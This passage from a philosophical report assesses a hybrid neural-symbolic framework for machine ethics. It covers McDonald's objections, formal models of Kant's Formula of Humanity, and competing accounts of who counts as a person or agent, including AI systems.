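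McDonald points out that the principle still permits too much. A world in which everyone ignored people in need might be awful, but it is possible, so a plan to ignore them passes. Kant accepted that such a world was possible but objected that nobody could rationally *will* it. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) offers a way to include this kind of case, using a logic with explicit rules of proof. In one example, Karli plans never to help anyone so that she has more time for leisure. Olson adds two background facts, that everyone wants leisure and that nobody stays alive without help. If everyone adopted Karli's plan, nobody would help her and she would die. But she has to be alive to will anything, so she contradicts herself by willing such a world.

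Another of Olson's proofs depends heavily on a factual assumption. To prove that Karli may not borrow money on a false promise, Olson assumes that people believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones. Taken literally, this is untrue, since people lend money every day even though many people lie. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches, and plans to add terms such as "few" and "most" to the logic. Observation would then have to show how many false promises it takes before lenders stop believing promises to repay. That would be hard to find out, but it is the kind of question Kim and colleagues want the learned part of the machine to answer.

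### Merging into traffic

The *utility principle* requires an action to do at least as much good as any ethical alternative:

◇ₐ∀B(E(C(a), B(a)) → u(C(a), A(a)) ≥ u(C(a), B(a)))

Here u measures the total net utility that the agent can expect an action to produce for everyone it affects. B stands for any alternative action, and E means that B is available under the same conditions, has a generalizable action plan, and respects other people's autonomy. In words, the formula is "Agent a can rationally believe that, for every available and ethical alternative B, doing A produces at least as much utility as doing B."

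In some parts of the world, drivers think it is wrong to pull out of a side street into moving traffic without waiting for a gap. Elsewhere they expect it and make room. Suppose a designer is writing rules for a car in the first kind of place. The test proposition is that pulling straight out produces at least as much utility as waiting. This is false there, because drivers on the main road don't expect the car to pull out and there could be an accident. A machine could learn this from people's views about acceptable driving, and accident records would be further evidence. The drivers' disapproval matters mainly because it helps to predict what they will do. Where drivers expect cars to pull out, the same principle could permit it.

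McDonald doubts that anyone would want a car that followed this principle. If he told it to take him to buy brie, it might reply that he could do something more beneficial to society. Kim and colleagues' example avoids this problem because it compares only two ways of entering a road. The principle itself covers every available alternative, so a designer would have to limit it, and Kim and colleagues do not explain how.

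### Getting in someone's way

The *autonomy principle* forbids an agent to adopt an action plan if rationality requires her to believe that it is inconsistent with somebody else's ethical action plan, unless that person has given informed consent. Kim and colleagues argue that anyone who interferes with another person's plan for certain reasons must accept that others could interfere with hers for the same reasons. She would then be deciding not to do what she decides to do. Agent a's plan is consistent with agent b's plan, which has reasons C′ and action A′, when this is true:

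◇ₐP(A(a) ∧ A′(b)) ∨ ¬□ₐP(C(a) ∧ C′(b))

In words, either agent a can rationally believe that both people could carry out their plans, or a can rationally believe that their reasons could never apply at the same time. If the reasons never apply together, the plans never conflict.

Suppose a pedestrian wants to catch a bus across the street and plans to cross if no cars are coming. She starts to cross without noticing a car, and a bystander pulls her back. His plan is to stop her if a car is coming and she is about to cross. She can't cross while he is holding her back, so the two actions are incompatible. But her plan never applies when his does, because hers requires that no car is coming. He has therefore not interfered with her plan, even though he used force. To apply the principle, a machine would need to detect the car and have some evidence that she meant to cross only if the road was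 clear.

Hooker and Kim reach different verdicts on two versions of the bus-stop case because a car is approaching in only one of them. They call grabbing a pedestrian when no car is coming "an obvious violation of autonomy", but find no violation when a car is approaching, as Kim and colleagues did three years later. McDonald quotes their description of the version without a car, which could give the mistaken impression that the framework's supporters changed their minds.

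The definition of a conflict did change between 2018 and 2021. In 2018, one action could interfere with another without the reverse being true. For example, pulling somebody off the street interferes with her crossing, but her crossing does not interfere with the pulling. Hooker and Kim did not analyse the notion of interference because they thought it was clear enough for practical purposes. The 2021 formula instead depends on whether both actions can happen, so if one person's plan conflicts with another's, the second also conflicts with the first.

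This makes one of McDonald's objections harder to answer. Two guests at a party both want the last slice of brie, and the one who reaches the table first takes it. He has done nothing wrong, yet he has made the other guest's plan impossible. A defender of the principle could reply that well-mannered guests plan to take the slice only if nobody else gets there first, so their reasons never apply together. That seems true of most guests, but the reply uses party etiquette to establish what the guests' plans are, when the principle was supposed to determine who may take the cheese.

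Kim and colleagues also apply the principle to a driving emergency. A pedestrian dashes in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. If the driver brakes hard, he will miss the pedestrian, but the car behind may hit him. The person in that car has plans that an injury would prevent. Kim and colleagues conclude that braking is still consistent with those plans, because the driver can rationally believe that the cars might not collide, even if that is improbable. He can't rationally believe that the pedestrian could carry out her own plans if he did not brake. Only braking passes the test, so he should brake, and he doesn't need to compare utilities. The relevant data would include stopping distances, the gap between the cars, and how often pedestrians survive being hit at that speed.

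### Norms inside the test propositions

In all these cases, Kim and colleagues take the test proposition from ethical theory and use observation to determine whether it is true. They add that each principle is only a necessary condition and that the list may be incomplete, so a plan that passes every test could still be wrong.

The division works only if observation can settle the test propositions. Kim and colleagues do not check the propositions for normative content. McDonald comments on rational belief and utility, but mainly as things a machine would struggle to compute. The rest of this section analyzes the wording of the test propositions, and the analysis is this report's own except where Olson is named.

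The watch case works well as a factual question. "Steal" may be a moral word, but replacing it throughout with "take without paying" would not change the result of the test. The forecast about locks and cameras contains nothing normative either.

The arrow, meaning "takes as justifying", also raises few problems. A report that a thief thinks her reasons justify the theft is descriptive, as is a pollster's report that many people find deception unethical. The difficulty is in choosing how to describe what she does. Olson gives the example of a murderer whose action one could truthfully describe as destroying a collection of cells. Under that description the logic might permit it. Olson concedes that choosing the right description probably still requires moral intuition and judgement. Hooker and Kim's rule about generality doesn't solve this, because it governs the reasons in a plan, not the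 description of the action. They leave people to identify the plans, but claim to need human judgement "only in matters of fact".

"Can rationally believe" is normative in a different way. A belief is rational when the evidence gives someone reason to hold it, so a test proposition that includes these words is not purely descriptive. Kim and colleagues nevertheless call the falsehood of the watch proposition "a fact about the world". This makes no difference in that case, since no sensible person would expect shops to leave their watches out while everyone stole them. It matters much more in the braking case. The possibility of an improbable escape is enough to make braking consistent with the plans of the person behind. But it is also physically possible, though unlikely, that the pedestrian would jump clear or get up unhurt, and Kim and colleagues don't count that in favour of driving on.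 They could reply that her chance is too small for anyone to rely on. The designer would then have to decide how small is too small, and that decision affects which people bear the risk.

The utility function requires an explicit choice of values. Kim and colleagues define utility as what the agent is rationally committed to valuing for its own sake, such as happiness, rather than what people generally value, so a survey could not supply the definition. They mention in a footnote that one might give priority to the worst off instead of adding up everyone's utility. Observation cannot settle that choice either. Once somebody has made these choices, comparing pulling out with waiting is a matter of predicting consequences.

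The restriction to ethical alternatives puts a moral condition into the test proposition. The machine could check that condition by first running the other two tests on each alternative, but the tests depend on one another. The utility principle compares only actions that respect autonomy, while the autonomy principle protects only ethical plans, and a plan has to pass the utility principle to be ethical. Kim and colleagues say that the definition applies recursively. That works for self-defence against a mugger, because the mugger's plan fails the generalization principle whatever anyone else is planning. With the two guests and their slice of brie, each plan's status could depend on the other's, in which case the recursion would never end.

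Informed consent is the hardest case for the division. Hooker and Kim discuss a machine that reminds a patient to take medication and reports a refusal to a supervisor, and in one version the patient then loses some privileges. They hold that this respects the patient's autonomy if the patient gave informed consent to it on entering the institution. The staff must be satisfied that the patient understood the consequences, and the patient must have had realistic alternatives to consenting. A machine can easily check for a signature, but whether an alternative was realistic can be partly a moral question. If the only other hospital was three hours away, for example, the answer depends partly on how much hardship one can fairly expect a sick person to accept.

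Designers could deal with some of these problems in advance by choosing a utility function and a rule about which risks to ignore, and defending both as part of the machine's principles. This would fit the spirit of the framework, since people would be making the value judgements openly. Questions about consent and how to describe actions are harder to settle in advance because they arise anew with every patient and plan. If the learned part of the machine has to settle them, its output will include value judgements as well as facts.

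### Whether a machine could run the tests

McDonald's capability objection is that machines could not do what the principles require, whether or not the principles are sound. He argued that judging what is rational to believe requires some conception of belief and rationality, which even the most sophisticated AI systems seemed to lack. A machine would also have to understand which conditions an agent takes to justify an action, and so understand the agent's psychology. In the watch case, it would have to imagine a world in which everyone acted on the same plan. He thought this went far beyond the pattern recognition that neural networks were good at, but allowed that a future system might manage it.

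The objection has less force if people apply the principles themselves. In Hooker and Kim's version, the programmer applies them, relying on what it is rational for the programmer to believe. A machine also doesn't have to imagine the universalised world if it can ask shop owners what they would do there. But Kim and colleagues also say that engineers could generate and evaluate test propositions automatically. Their paper borrows the notation of modal logic without defining rules of deduction or a formal semantics, so a programmer who tried to automate the tests would have no ready procedure for working out what ◇ₐ permits.

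McDonald's article appeared in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers have since tested language models on tasks much closer to the ones he had in mind. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee, Calcott and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 moral dilemmas. They used another language model to assess whether each model's reasoning met the criteria. For a separate set of 150 dilemmas, they asked models to reason within one of five ethical theories. The models averaged 65.9 per cent on Kantian ethics, their best result, and 64.8 per cent on act utilitarianism.

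The models did worse at explaining how competing considerations bear on one another. Chiu and colleagues report that they met an average of 41.5 per cent of the criteria for this, although the scores listed for the fourteen models average 47.9 per cent. For comparison, the experts' essays, which were about 500 words long and meant to be high-quality, averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 on the benchmark's overall score, where a perfect response would get 1.

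Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the benchmark underestimates the models. They gave models the experts' task of writing criteria for judging an analysis of each dilemma. The criteria written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of what the experts' criteria contained. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the experts' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own standard. After GPT-5.4 proposed more general wordings and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, the average score of thirteen models, including these two, rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent.

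This is good evidence that language models know which considerations matter in a moral dilemma, but weaker evidence that they can apply them, because some very small models wrote criteria almost as well. LLaMA 3.2 3B covered 81.2 per cent, not far behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its own analyses of the dilemmas scored much lower. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their results are limited to structured dilemmas, and that the criteria cannot test whether a recommendation follows logically from the reasoning. They also cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in cases with little ambiguity. A machine that judged what a driver can rationally believe would have to be less easily swayed by irrelevant context.

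None of these studies had models carry out the tests that Kim and colleagues describe. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), which examines the explanations that models give in moral dilemmas, holds that behaviour alone cannot show whether models genuinely reason morally. An engineer may not need to know this if the machine's verdicts are reliable enough. McDonald's doubt that machines could handle the hypothetical reasoning in Kim and colleagues' tests at all now looks too pessimistic, but it remains unclear whether they can do it reliably enough to control a car or report a patient.

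McDonald also makes a conceptual objection, that no purely descriptive information could be enough to recognise a person or to tell when someone is treating a person as a mere means. Better models do not answer this objection by themselves. A language model that learnt to recognise informed consent as reliably as an experienced nurse does would meet the capability objection, at least for consent. But if it did so by learning how much hardship is fair to expect of a patient, it would have learnt some ethics. Kim and colleagues wanted none of the normative judgements to come from learning, so they could not use such a model as a source of plain facts.

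## Whether a description can settle who is a person

Kant's Formula of Humanity requires people to treat humanity, in themselves or in anyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. People use one another all the time, as a passenger uses a taxi driver to get home, and Kant had no objection to that. His example of what the formula forbids is borrowing money on a promise one does not intend to keep. The borrower treats the lender as nothing more than a source of cash. Kim and colleagues trace their autonomy principle to this formula, although they word it differently. McDonald thinks they need the formula itself, and that their machine could not apply it. His argument has five steps:

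1. An action can pass all three of Kim and colleagues' tests and still treat somebody as a mere means.
2. A machine that is to avoid such actions therefore needs the Formula of Humanity as well.
3. To apply the formula, the machine must recognise persons and tell when someone is using a person merely as a means.
4. Both tasks take ethical insight, because the answers are not obvious from the descriptive facts.
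5. The neural networks in the hybrid framework supply only descriptive facts, so they probably cannot do either task.

### Lock and Veer

McDonald supports the first step with two imagined cases. In Lock, a driver buys an autonomous car under terms that keep its doors locked unless she is doing whatever most benefits the greatest number of people. McDonald argues that this arrangement passes every test, because the driver agreed to it, we can conceive of a world in which everyone agreed to it, and it maximises utility. Yet a driver who cannot get out until her plans are useful enough is a mere means to the general good. McDonald thinks she was wrong to sign, because she was agreeing to let others use her future self.

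Lock may not pass that easily. The utility principle requires comparing locking the doors with leaving them unlocked, and the misery of the people inside counts against locking them. The generalization principle also requires more than a conceivable world. The designer's reason for the lock, presumably that it gets people to do more good, must still hold when every car has one, and it might not if everybody cycled instead. But these are questions about what would happen, so McDonald could change the story until the answers favoured him.

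The driver's consent is harder to deal with. Kim and colleagues treat informed consent as an extra condition in a person's own action plan. A volunteer in a drug trial who knows that the drug may make her ill plans to go to work on Monday *if she is well enough*, so the illness does not conflict with her plan. Similarly, a driver who accepts the lock plans to get out at the cheese shop if the car lets her. But suppose she then hears that her mother has collapsed and decides to get out at once, whatever the car allows. The definition leaves open whether her consent in the showroom covers this new plan. If it doesn't, Lock violates her autonomy. If it does, the framework would also let a man sell himself into slavery, provided he understood the contract and had realistic alternatives. Kim and colleagues would presumably not welcome that result, since they name enslavement as an extreme violation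 of autonomy.

In Veer, everybody drives an autonomous car, and all of society has agreed that when a crash seems inevitable, a car may save its occupants by swerving towards a pedestrian, or towards a group of pedestrians if the occupants outnumber them. McDonald based the case on John Harris's "The Survival Lottery" (1975), in which a society kills healthy people chosen by lot so that their organs can save a larger number of people. He holds that Veer passes all three tests, and that the agreement is still wrong because it treats innocent bystanders as a means of saving the people in the cars.

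Without the agreement, Veer would clearly fail. Kim and colleagues think that a driver who doesn't brake for a pedestrian violates the pedestrian's autonomy, so a driver who steers into one surely does too. Veer would fail even though nobody knows in advance whom the cars will hit, because in a footnote they extend the autonomy principle to cases like throwing a bomb into a crowd, which is bound to ruin somebody's plans but not any particular person's. The number of lives saved couldn't justify the policy either, because the utility principle compares only actions that pass the other tests.

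Whether Veer passes therefore depends on the agreement, and it is hard to see how all of society could have made it. Toddlers use pavements, and they cannot give informed consent. Hooker and Kim also require that people have realistic alternatives to consenting, but anyone who rejected the policy would still have to cross the road. So Veer, as McDonald describes it, probably fails. A version in which the cars swerved only towards adults who had freely signed up might pass.

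McDonald would condemn the narrower version too, since he thinks the pedestrians' agreement does not excuse sacrificing them. His disagreement with Kim and colleagues about how much consent can justify is a moral one, and it also affects how one reads Kant. *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) says the false promise is wrong because the borrower deceives the lender and the lender does not consent. Those reasons do not apply to Lock or the narrower Veer, where nobody deceives anyone and everyone has consented. McDonald needs a stricter reading, on which using people can wrong them even if they freely agreed to it.

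### Calculating who is a mere means

Whether a machine could apply the Formula of Humanity is partly a practical question, and somebody has tried. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, describe a working program that does so. A programmer first gives it a model of the situation. The model lists the available actions, their consequences, the equations that connect them, the goal of each action, a set P of moral patients, and a table of which actions and consequences affect which patients for better or worse. The program then permits an action only if this holds:

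for every p in P, Means(p) → End(p)

If the action treats a patient as a means, it must also treat her as an end. It treats her as an end if at least one of its goals affects her positively and none affects her negatively. Lindner and Bentzen offer two definitions of treating someone as a means. On Reading 1, the action treats her as a means if it affects her through something that helps to cause one of its goals. On Reading 2, it does so if any of its direct consequences affects her.

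The results can be surprisingly strict. Suppose Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice so thrilled. Everyone benefits, but the program forbids the gift because Bob treats Alice's happiness only as a means of pleasing Celia. If Alice's happiness is also one of his goals, the program permits the gift.

Lindner and Bentzen also model the familiar dilemma in which pulling a lever diverts a tram from five people to one. On Reading 1, pulling the lever does not treat the one as a means, because the five would still be saved if he somehow survived. Likewise, the car in Veer does not use the pedestrian as a means, because the passengers would be just as safe if she jumped clear. Lindner and Bentzen think Reading 1 is probably closest to what people ordinarily mean by treating someone as a means. This is awkward for McDonald, who wants the Formula of Humanity to forbid Veer.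 Reading 2 does forbid it, but it also forbids pulling the lever. But McDonald also allows that sacrificing the few for the many may instead be a failure to value each person as an end. In that case, the duty to treat people as ends forbids the sacrifice, whether or not it also uses anyone as a means.

The result for Lock is different. The car gets the driver to do good by locking her in, so she counts as a means even under Reading 1. But the manufacturer could get the program to permit the lock by adding a line to a file that lists some benefit to the driver among the car's goals, as long as no listed goal harms her.

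The formula also gives people a duty to help others with their ends, which McDonald counts as an advantage over principles that only forbid things. Lindner and Bentzen had to add this duty separately. On either reading, their program lets Bob walk away while Alice drowns, because he is not using her for anything. They therefore tell the agent to choose, among the permitted actions, one whose goals benefit the most moral patients.

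All of this takes the set of moral patients as given. In the file for one of their examples, about a man in pain who is considering suicide, the only patient listed is "Bob". The programmer has to enter that name. If it were left out, the program would not forbid killing him, because the rule covers only listed patients. The verdict depends just as much on the table of effects. The program forbids suicide because the file does not list Bob's death as good for him, although he wants it as a relief from pain. Listing it as good would reverse the verdict. Olson criticises the program for relying on an informal and subjective notion of what affects people.

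So a machine can work out mechanically who is a mere means once someone has told it who matters, what is good or bad for them, and what the action is for. This answers part of McDonald's objection, because the final step of telling a means from a mere means need not take any special insight. But whoever prepared the file with this information already needed much of that insight.

### Five accounts of a person

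McDonald imagines object-recognition software so good that it never confuses a human being with anything else. He argues that it would still not capture the notion of a person in moral philosophy, because philosophers have defined that notion in many incompatible ways. He mentions five:

- Kant thought that persons are special because they can govern themselves by moral rules.
- Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, points to the ability to use principles to make oneself into a unified self.
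- Harry Frankfurt thought that a person has desires about her own desires, as when a smoker wants not to want cigarettes.
- R. Jay Wallace criticises Frankfurt and thinks that what distinguishes persons is their ability to respond to reasons.
- Peter Singer, the ethicist known for his work on animals, counts some nonhuman animals as persons and denies that all human beings are. His test is roughly whether a being is rational and aware of itself.

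McDonald does not compare these accounts on particular cases, but three cases show how far apart they are.

| Test for being a person | A newborn baby | A chimpanzee | An AI system that explains its choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governs itself by moral rules (Kant) | Not yet | No | Only if it adopts the rules for itself |
| Unifies itself by using principles (Korsgaard) | Not yet | Probably not | Unclear |
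| Has desires about its desires (Frankfurt) | Not yet | No, according to Frankfurt | Only if it has desires at all |
| Responds to reasons (Wallace) | Not yet | Perhaps to simple ones | Perhaps |
| Is rational and self-aware (Peter Singer) | No | Yes | Only if it is self-aware |

Peter Singer and Harry Frankfurt could agree on everything the chimpanzee does and still disagree about whether she is a person, because her behaviour does not show which test of personhood to use.

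Newborns are a more serious problem, because they fail every test. Kant called newborn children persons, but it is hard to see how a baby governs herself by moral rules. If engineers used any of these tests to decide whom a machine may not treat as a mere means, the rule would not protect babies. An obvious remedy is to separate moral agents, who can do right and wrong, from moral patients, whose treatment matters for their own sake. Babies are patients long before they are agents. McDonald mentions both notions when he explains what he means by a person, so some of the philosophers whose disagreement he reports may have been answering different questions. Korsgaard and Allen Wood have argued on Kantian grounds for moral concern towards beings that are not rational, including babies and animals. But a rule that covers patients requires an account of what makes a being a patient, and philosophers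 disagree about that too.

### Adding the value afterwards

A defender of the hybrid framework can reply that disagreement over a definition does not prevent people from applying it. People could choose a descriptive test for being a person, add "Never treat a being that passes this test merely as a means" to the machine's principles, and use the learned system to identify which beings pass.

John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* defines a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as the same thing at different times and places. Locke distinguished being a person from being human. He retold a traveller's story about a parrot in Brazil that answered questions sensibly, and thought that anyone who heard a parrot reason would call it a very intelligent parrot but not a man. His definition of a person seems descriptive, but later in the same chapter he called "person"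 a "forensic term", used to assign actions and their merit to somebody. Philosophers have disagreed ever since about whether the word names a kind of being or a moral and legal status.

In "Abortion and Infanticide" (1972), Michael Tooley used "person" to mean something with a serious moral right to life. He then argued separately that only a being with a concept of itself as a continuing subject of experiences has that right. Joel Feinberg distinguished two senses of the word. A person in the descriptive sense has traits such as consciousness, self-awareness, and the ability to reason and plan, whereas a person in the normative sense has rights or duties. Moving from the descriptive sense to the normative one requires a moral argument. This distinction suits Kim and colleagues' approach well, because the principles can include the moral argument while the learned system identifies who is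 a person in the descriptive sense.

Daniel Dennett's "Conditions of Personhood" (1976) is less helpful to them. His conditions include rationality, the ability to communicate in language, and a kind of self-consciousness. Another is that others take a certain attitude towards the being, so whether it is a person depends partly on how they treat it. Dennett concluded that the concept of a person is "inescapably normative". Human beings only approximate the ideal, and he thought any "passing grade" would be arbitrary. Engineers would have to set such a grade, much as somebody had to choose the threshold for "high-risk" in Rivelli's hospital example. They can do so openly, as part of the principles, but observing chimpanzees will not show them where to set it.

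How well the reply works also depends on which test people choose. Frankfurt's test is psychological. It is difficult to discover whether somebody has desires about her desires, but doing so doesn't require knowing which desires are good. Kant's test is whether somebody governs herself by moral rules, and applying it requires telling a moral rule from a mere habit. Wallace's test has a similar difficulty if responding to reasons means responding to *good* reasons. A reckless driver responds to the fact that he is late, so one would have to judge whether that is a good reason to drive as he does.

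McDonald is therefore right that neither the facts nor a detector of human beings would settle who is a person. But this doesn't show that a machine needs ethical insight to recognise persons once people have chosen a descriptive test. His objection would be stronger if every plausible test contained a hidden moral judgement, but Frankfurt's, at least, does not seem to contain one.

### Who counts as an agent in the hybrid framework

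Kim and colleagues need some answer to the question of who is a person even without the Formula of Humanity. Their generalization principle contains the words "for every agent *x*", and their autonomy principle protects the plans of other agents. A machine cannot run either test until it has been told, or has worked out, which things are agents.

*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker, 2018), by one of the framework's creators, gives the fullest answer. Hooker counts something as an agent if one can reasonably explain some of its behaviour by the reasons it gives, as well as by physical causes. A mosquito is not an agent, because nobody can sensibly suppose that it considered its hunger and decided to bite. A household robot could be one. If its owner asked why it had left the dishes unwashed, it might answer that its joints were starting to rust and that its mechanic had advised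 it to avoid water until they had a rustproof coating. Hooker thinks an owner who can routinely have such conversations with the robot can rationally regard it as an agent, even if the owner knows its program well enough to predict everything it does. Today's language models can hold a conversation like this, so whether they are agents by Hooker's test depends largely on whether the reasons they give explain what they do.

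Hooker accepts that the owner therefore may not lie to the robot just because it is convenient, or throw it away when he wants a new one. The owner may lock it in a closet while he is on holiday if it would otherwise only wreck the furniture. But Hooker doubts that machines are similar enough to sentient creatures for anyone to owe them happiness.

A newborn baby is the opposite of this robot. Her happiness counts under the utility principle, but she gives no reasons for her actions, so she has no action plans for the autonomy principle to protect. Kim and colleagues argue that murder is wrong because it prevents many plans, and she has none yet. They might reply that the plans she will have later should count, or that killing her would ruin her parents' plans. Without an addition like one of these, their autonomy principle protects a robot that gives reasons more directly than it protects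 a baby.

Hooker's test is also less descriptive than it looks. He holds that unethical behaviour has no coherent reasons behind it and so, strictly speaking, is not action. An agent is a being capable of action, so to classify something as an agent, a machine would need to know that the thing can behave in ways that pass the ethical tests. But the machine needs to know who the agents are before it can run those tests. In practice, a conversation about rust might be convincing enough, but if "agent" has this meaning, calling something an agent is partly an ethical claim.

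Regarding the robot as an agent is also partly a choice. An owner could talk to it while insisting that it was only a machine. Hooker recognizes that this attitude is dangerous, because people have refused to regard human beings of other races and religions as moral agents. He cites Alan Gewirth's argument that such a refusal is irrational, but is not certain that it applies to anything except humans. He therefore makes a weaker claim about machines: if we *choose* to deal with them as agents, consistency commits us to regarding them as agents. He assumes that we will make that choice.

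### Personhood as something people confer

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, argue that personhood is entirely a matter of choice. They regard it as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers on something, often to solve a practical problem, and they deny that it has an essence to discover. A society can confer these without anyone having to believe that the recipient is conscious. In maritime law, for example, a court can arrest a ship. Ships can do great damage while their owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so the law treats the ship as the defendant and lets the court sell it to pay for the harm. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person. The law recognises the river as an ancestor of the local Māori people, who have a duty to care for it.

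Leibo and colleagues conclude that societies can assign the rights and responsibilities of personhood separately, since the ship has responsibilities and the river is owed care. They imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it causes harm, there is nobody to sue. A court could treat it like the ship and seize its money or software, without giving it a vote or deciding whether it has experiences.

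They think that a view based on an essence, such as consciousness or rationality, forces people to choose between granting something all the rights of a human being and treating it as a mere thing. That does not seem to follow, because different capacities can support different duties. Hooker, for example, bases his view on capacities and still thinks a robot could have a claim to its autonomy without a claim to happiness.

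If personhood is a status that society confers, a machine's task would be easier, because whether a society has granted the status is a descriptive question that the machine could answer by checking a register. Leibo and colleagues require that a person have something like an address, so that others can identify it and hold it to account. But societies have withheld the status from people who should have had it. Killmister, who also regards "human" as a socially constructed kind, points out that a society could confer it on only a small subset of *Homo sapiens*. A machine that relied on the register in such a society would correctly find that a slave did not have the status of a person, and would treat him as a non-person.

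Leibo and colleagues can say that a slave who demands recognition as a person is not mistaken about whom society currently recognizes. On their theory, calling someone a person is an emphatic political claim about which obligations should take precedence. But then the fact that society recognizes some people and not others does not settle whom it *ought* to recognize. They would decide that by asking which arrangement is more useful, and slavery was useful to the slaveholders. Somebody has to decide whose interests count when a society works out what is useful, which is very close to deciding who is a person.

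### Recognising a human being

The views so far all treat "human being" as a plain biological description and look for moral significance elsewhere. Some philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein reject this starting point. In *We Are Human Beings, and We Value Human Life*, Burley (2020) discusses a disagreement between several of them and Hans-Johann Glock, who is also influenced by Wittgenstein but thinks the rational way to determine an animal's moral status is to examine its mental capacities.

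Cora Diamond thinks that this method misses what matters in our relations with both people and animals. For many people, understanding what a human being is, and how humans differ from animals, includes understanding that humans are not something to eat. They did not infer this from a list of human capacities. Raimond Gaita similarly claims that someone who could not see why grief or remorse might be fitting would not fully understand what it is for a person to die. Alice Crary argues more generally that moral significance can be part of what a creature really is, so understanding the creature better includes understanding how to treat it.

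The strongest evidence for their view comes from people with severe cognitive impairments. If moral status depends on an individual's capacities, a profoundly impaired person should matter less than other people. Crary observes that most of us believe almost the opposite, that such people deserve special care and that there is something particularly hateful about hurting them. Glock tries to account for their moral status by pointing to simple facial expressions and gestures that are distinctly human. Burley replies that a person in a coma may have neither. Glock also mentions that "we begat and gave birth to these individuals", and says that we are human beings and value human life. Burley argues that Glock is then no longer relying on capacities and has arrived at Diamond's starting point.

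One of the journal's reviewers suggested that Glock could avoid this by making moral status depend on the capacities that are normal for a species. A comatose man would then have moral status because members of his species normally talk and think. Burley thinks the idea is worth examining but denies that it is Glock's. It would suit an engineer, because the perfect detector of human beings that McDonald imagined would then protect the baby and the comatose man, although it would need another principle for chimpanzees and robots.

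Diamond would object to that detector. McDonald grants that it could distinguish humans from nonhumans and denies only that it would identify persons. If Diamond is right, McDonald grants too much, because the ordinary notion of a human being is already a moral one. A nurse who understands that the man in the coma is a human being speaks to him by name and draws the curtain before washing him. A machine could label him correctly every time without doing any of this. Engineers could add rules about names and curtains, but on Diamond's view the nurse doesn't need a separate rule for each case, because she understands that he is a human being.

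Critics have good reason to distrust this appeal to understanding. Burley objects that Diamond, Crary and Gaita choose literary and real-life examples that promote their own moral vision, then imply that the examples reveal how things really are. A slaveholder might have described his own sense of who was fully human just as confidently. Diamond's defenders can answer that the appeal is to the responses a human being deserves, not whatever responses people happen to have. But this gives a machine's designers no independent way to tell which responses are deserved, whereas they can at least debate a list of capacities, whatever its faults.

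The word "human" can support opposite conclusions. Battaglia, in *A Tale of Two Anthropocentric Abstractions* (2026), notes that people appeal to "the human" both to justify actions and to expose injustice. She argues that these uses are consistent, and that the idea can properly guide action if it stands for responsibility towards others instead of superiority over them. She draws on P. F. Strawson's distinction between managing someone as a problem and dealing with him as a participant, whom one can resent or thank. She thinks people could in principle extend the second attitude to animals and artificial agents. Her account gives Diamond some support, since it connects the idea of the human with emotional responses. But Battaglia wants to revise the concept, whereas Diamond mostly wants to remind people of the one they have.

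Psychologists can study which concept people have. The philosopher Ben Phillips mentions a T-shirt sold to vegans and vegetarians with the slogan "Real humans don't kill non-humans." Its wearers know that butchers belong to *Homo sapiens*. Phillips explains the slogan by arguing that "human" is a dual character concept, which has a descriptive sense and a normative sense with independent criteria. "Scientist" is a standard example. Someone who runs experiments all day but does not care whether the results are true is a scientist in the descriptive sense, but people may still say that he is not a true scientist. For "human", the descriptive sense is membership of the species, and the normative sense is mainly a deep commitment to good moral values.

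In *They're Not True Humans* (2022), Phillips used this idea to explain why people who dehumanize their victims often still attribute uniquely human traits to them. They may regard the victims as human in the descriptive sense but not in the normative one. Four experiments gave evidence that people have a dual character concept of humanity.

These findings only partly support McDonald. They confirm that "human" has a moral use that no detector of *Homo sapiens* would capture. But the two sets of criteria are independent, so a machine could apply the descriptive one by itself, as a split design requires. And the normative sense that Phillips describes concerns how good someone is, whereas McDonald needs one that fits the Formula of Humanity, which concerns what others owe a person, however bad he is. On Lindner and Bentzen's literal version of the formula, someone who fights off a murderer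 must also aim to benefit him in some way, such as by keeping him out of jail. A machine that learnt the word "human" from ordinary speech could pick up both the descriptive sense and Phillips's normative one, and might then stop protecting anyone whom enough people had called less than human.

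## Whether a concept that describes and evaluates can be split in two

McDonald believes that *person* both describes and evaluates. *Cruel*, *rude* and *courageous* seem to do both too, and a moral machine would need all of them. Since the 1950s, philosophers have argued about whether such thick concepts can be separated into a plain description and a value judgement about whatever fits it.

### Rude, lewd and prunes

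Philippa Foot began the argument in 1958 with the word "rude". She thought that anyone who accepted that a man had caused offence by indicating a lack of respect could not consistently deny that he had been rude. But calling him rude condemns him, much as calling his behaviour bad does. If Foot was right, a condemnation can follow from a description, which the is–ought gap is supposed to rule out.

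In 1963 R. M. Hare, a non-cognitivist, replied by applying Foot's reasoning to a slur. By that reasoning, anyone who accepts that a man is a native of Germany must also accept that he is a "kraut". Because "kraut" is a term of contempt, knowing where he was born would commit people to despising him. Hare thought that this inference had the same form as Foot's inference to "rude", and that both must therefore be faulty. People who do not feel the contempt say "German" instead. English has no neutral equivalent of "rude", but Hare thought that one was possible, and that speakers could already cancel the word's condemnation by using a certain tone of voice.

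Slurs may not work in the same way as words like "rude". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* therefore rebuilds Hare's reply with "lewd":

- This is an overt sexual display.
- So it is lewd.
- So it is bad in a certain way.

If each line follows from the one before, the last follows from the first. But many people see nothing bad in an overt sexual display, and they do not seem to be contradicting themselves.

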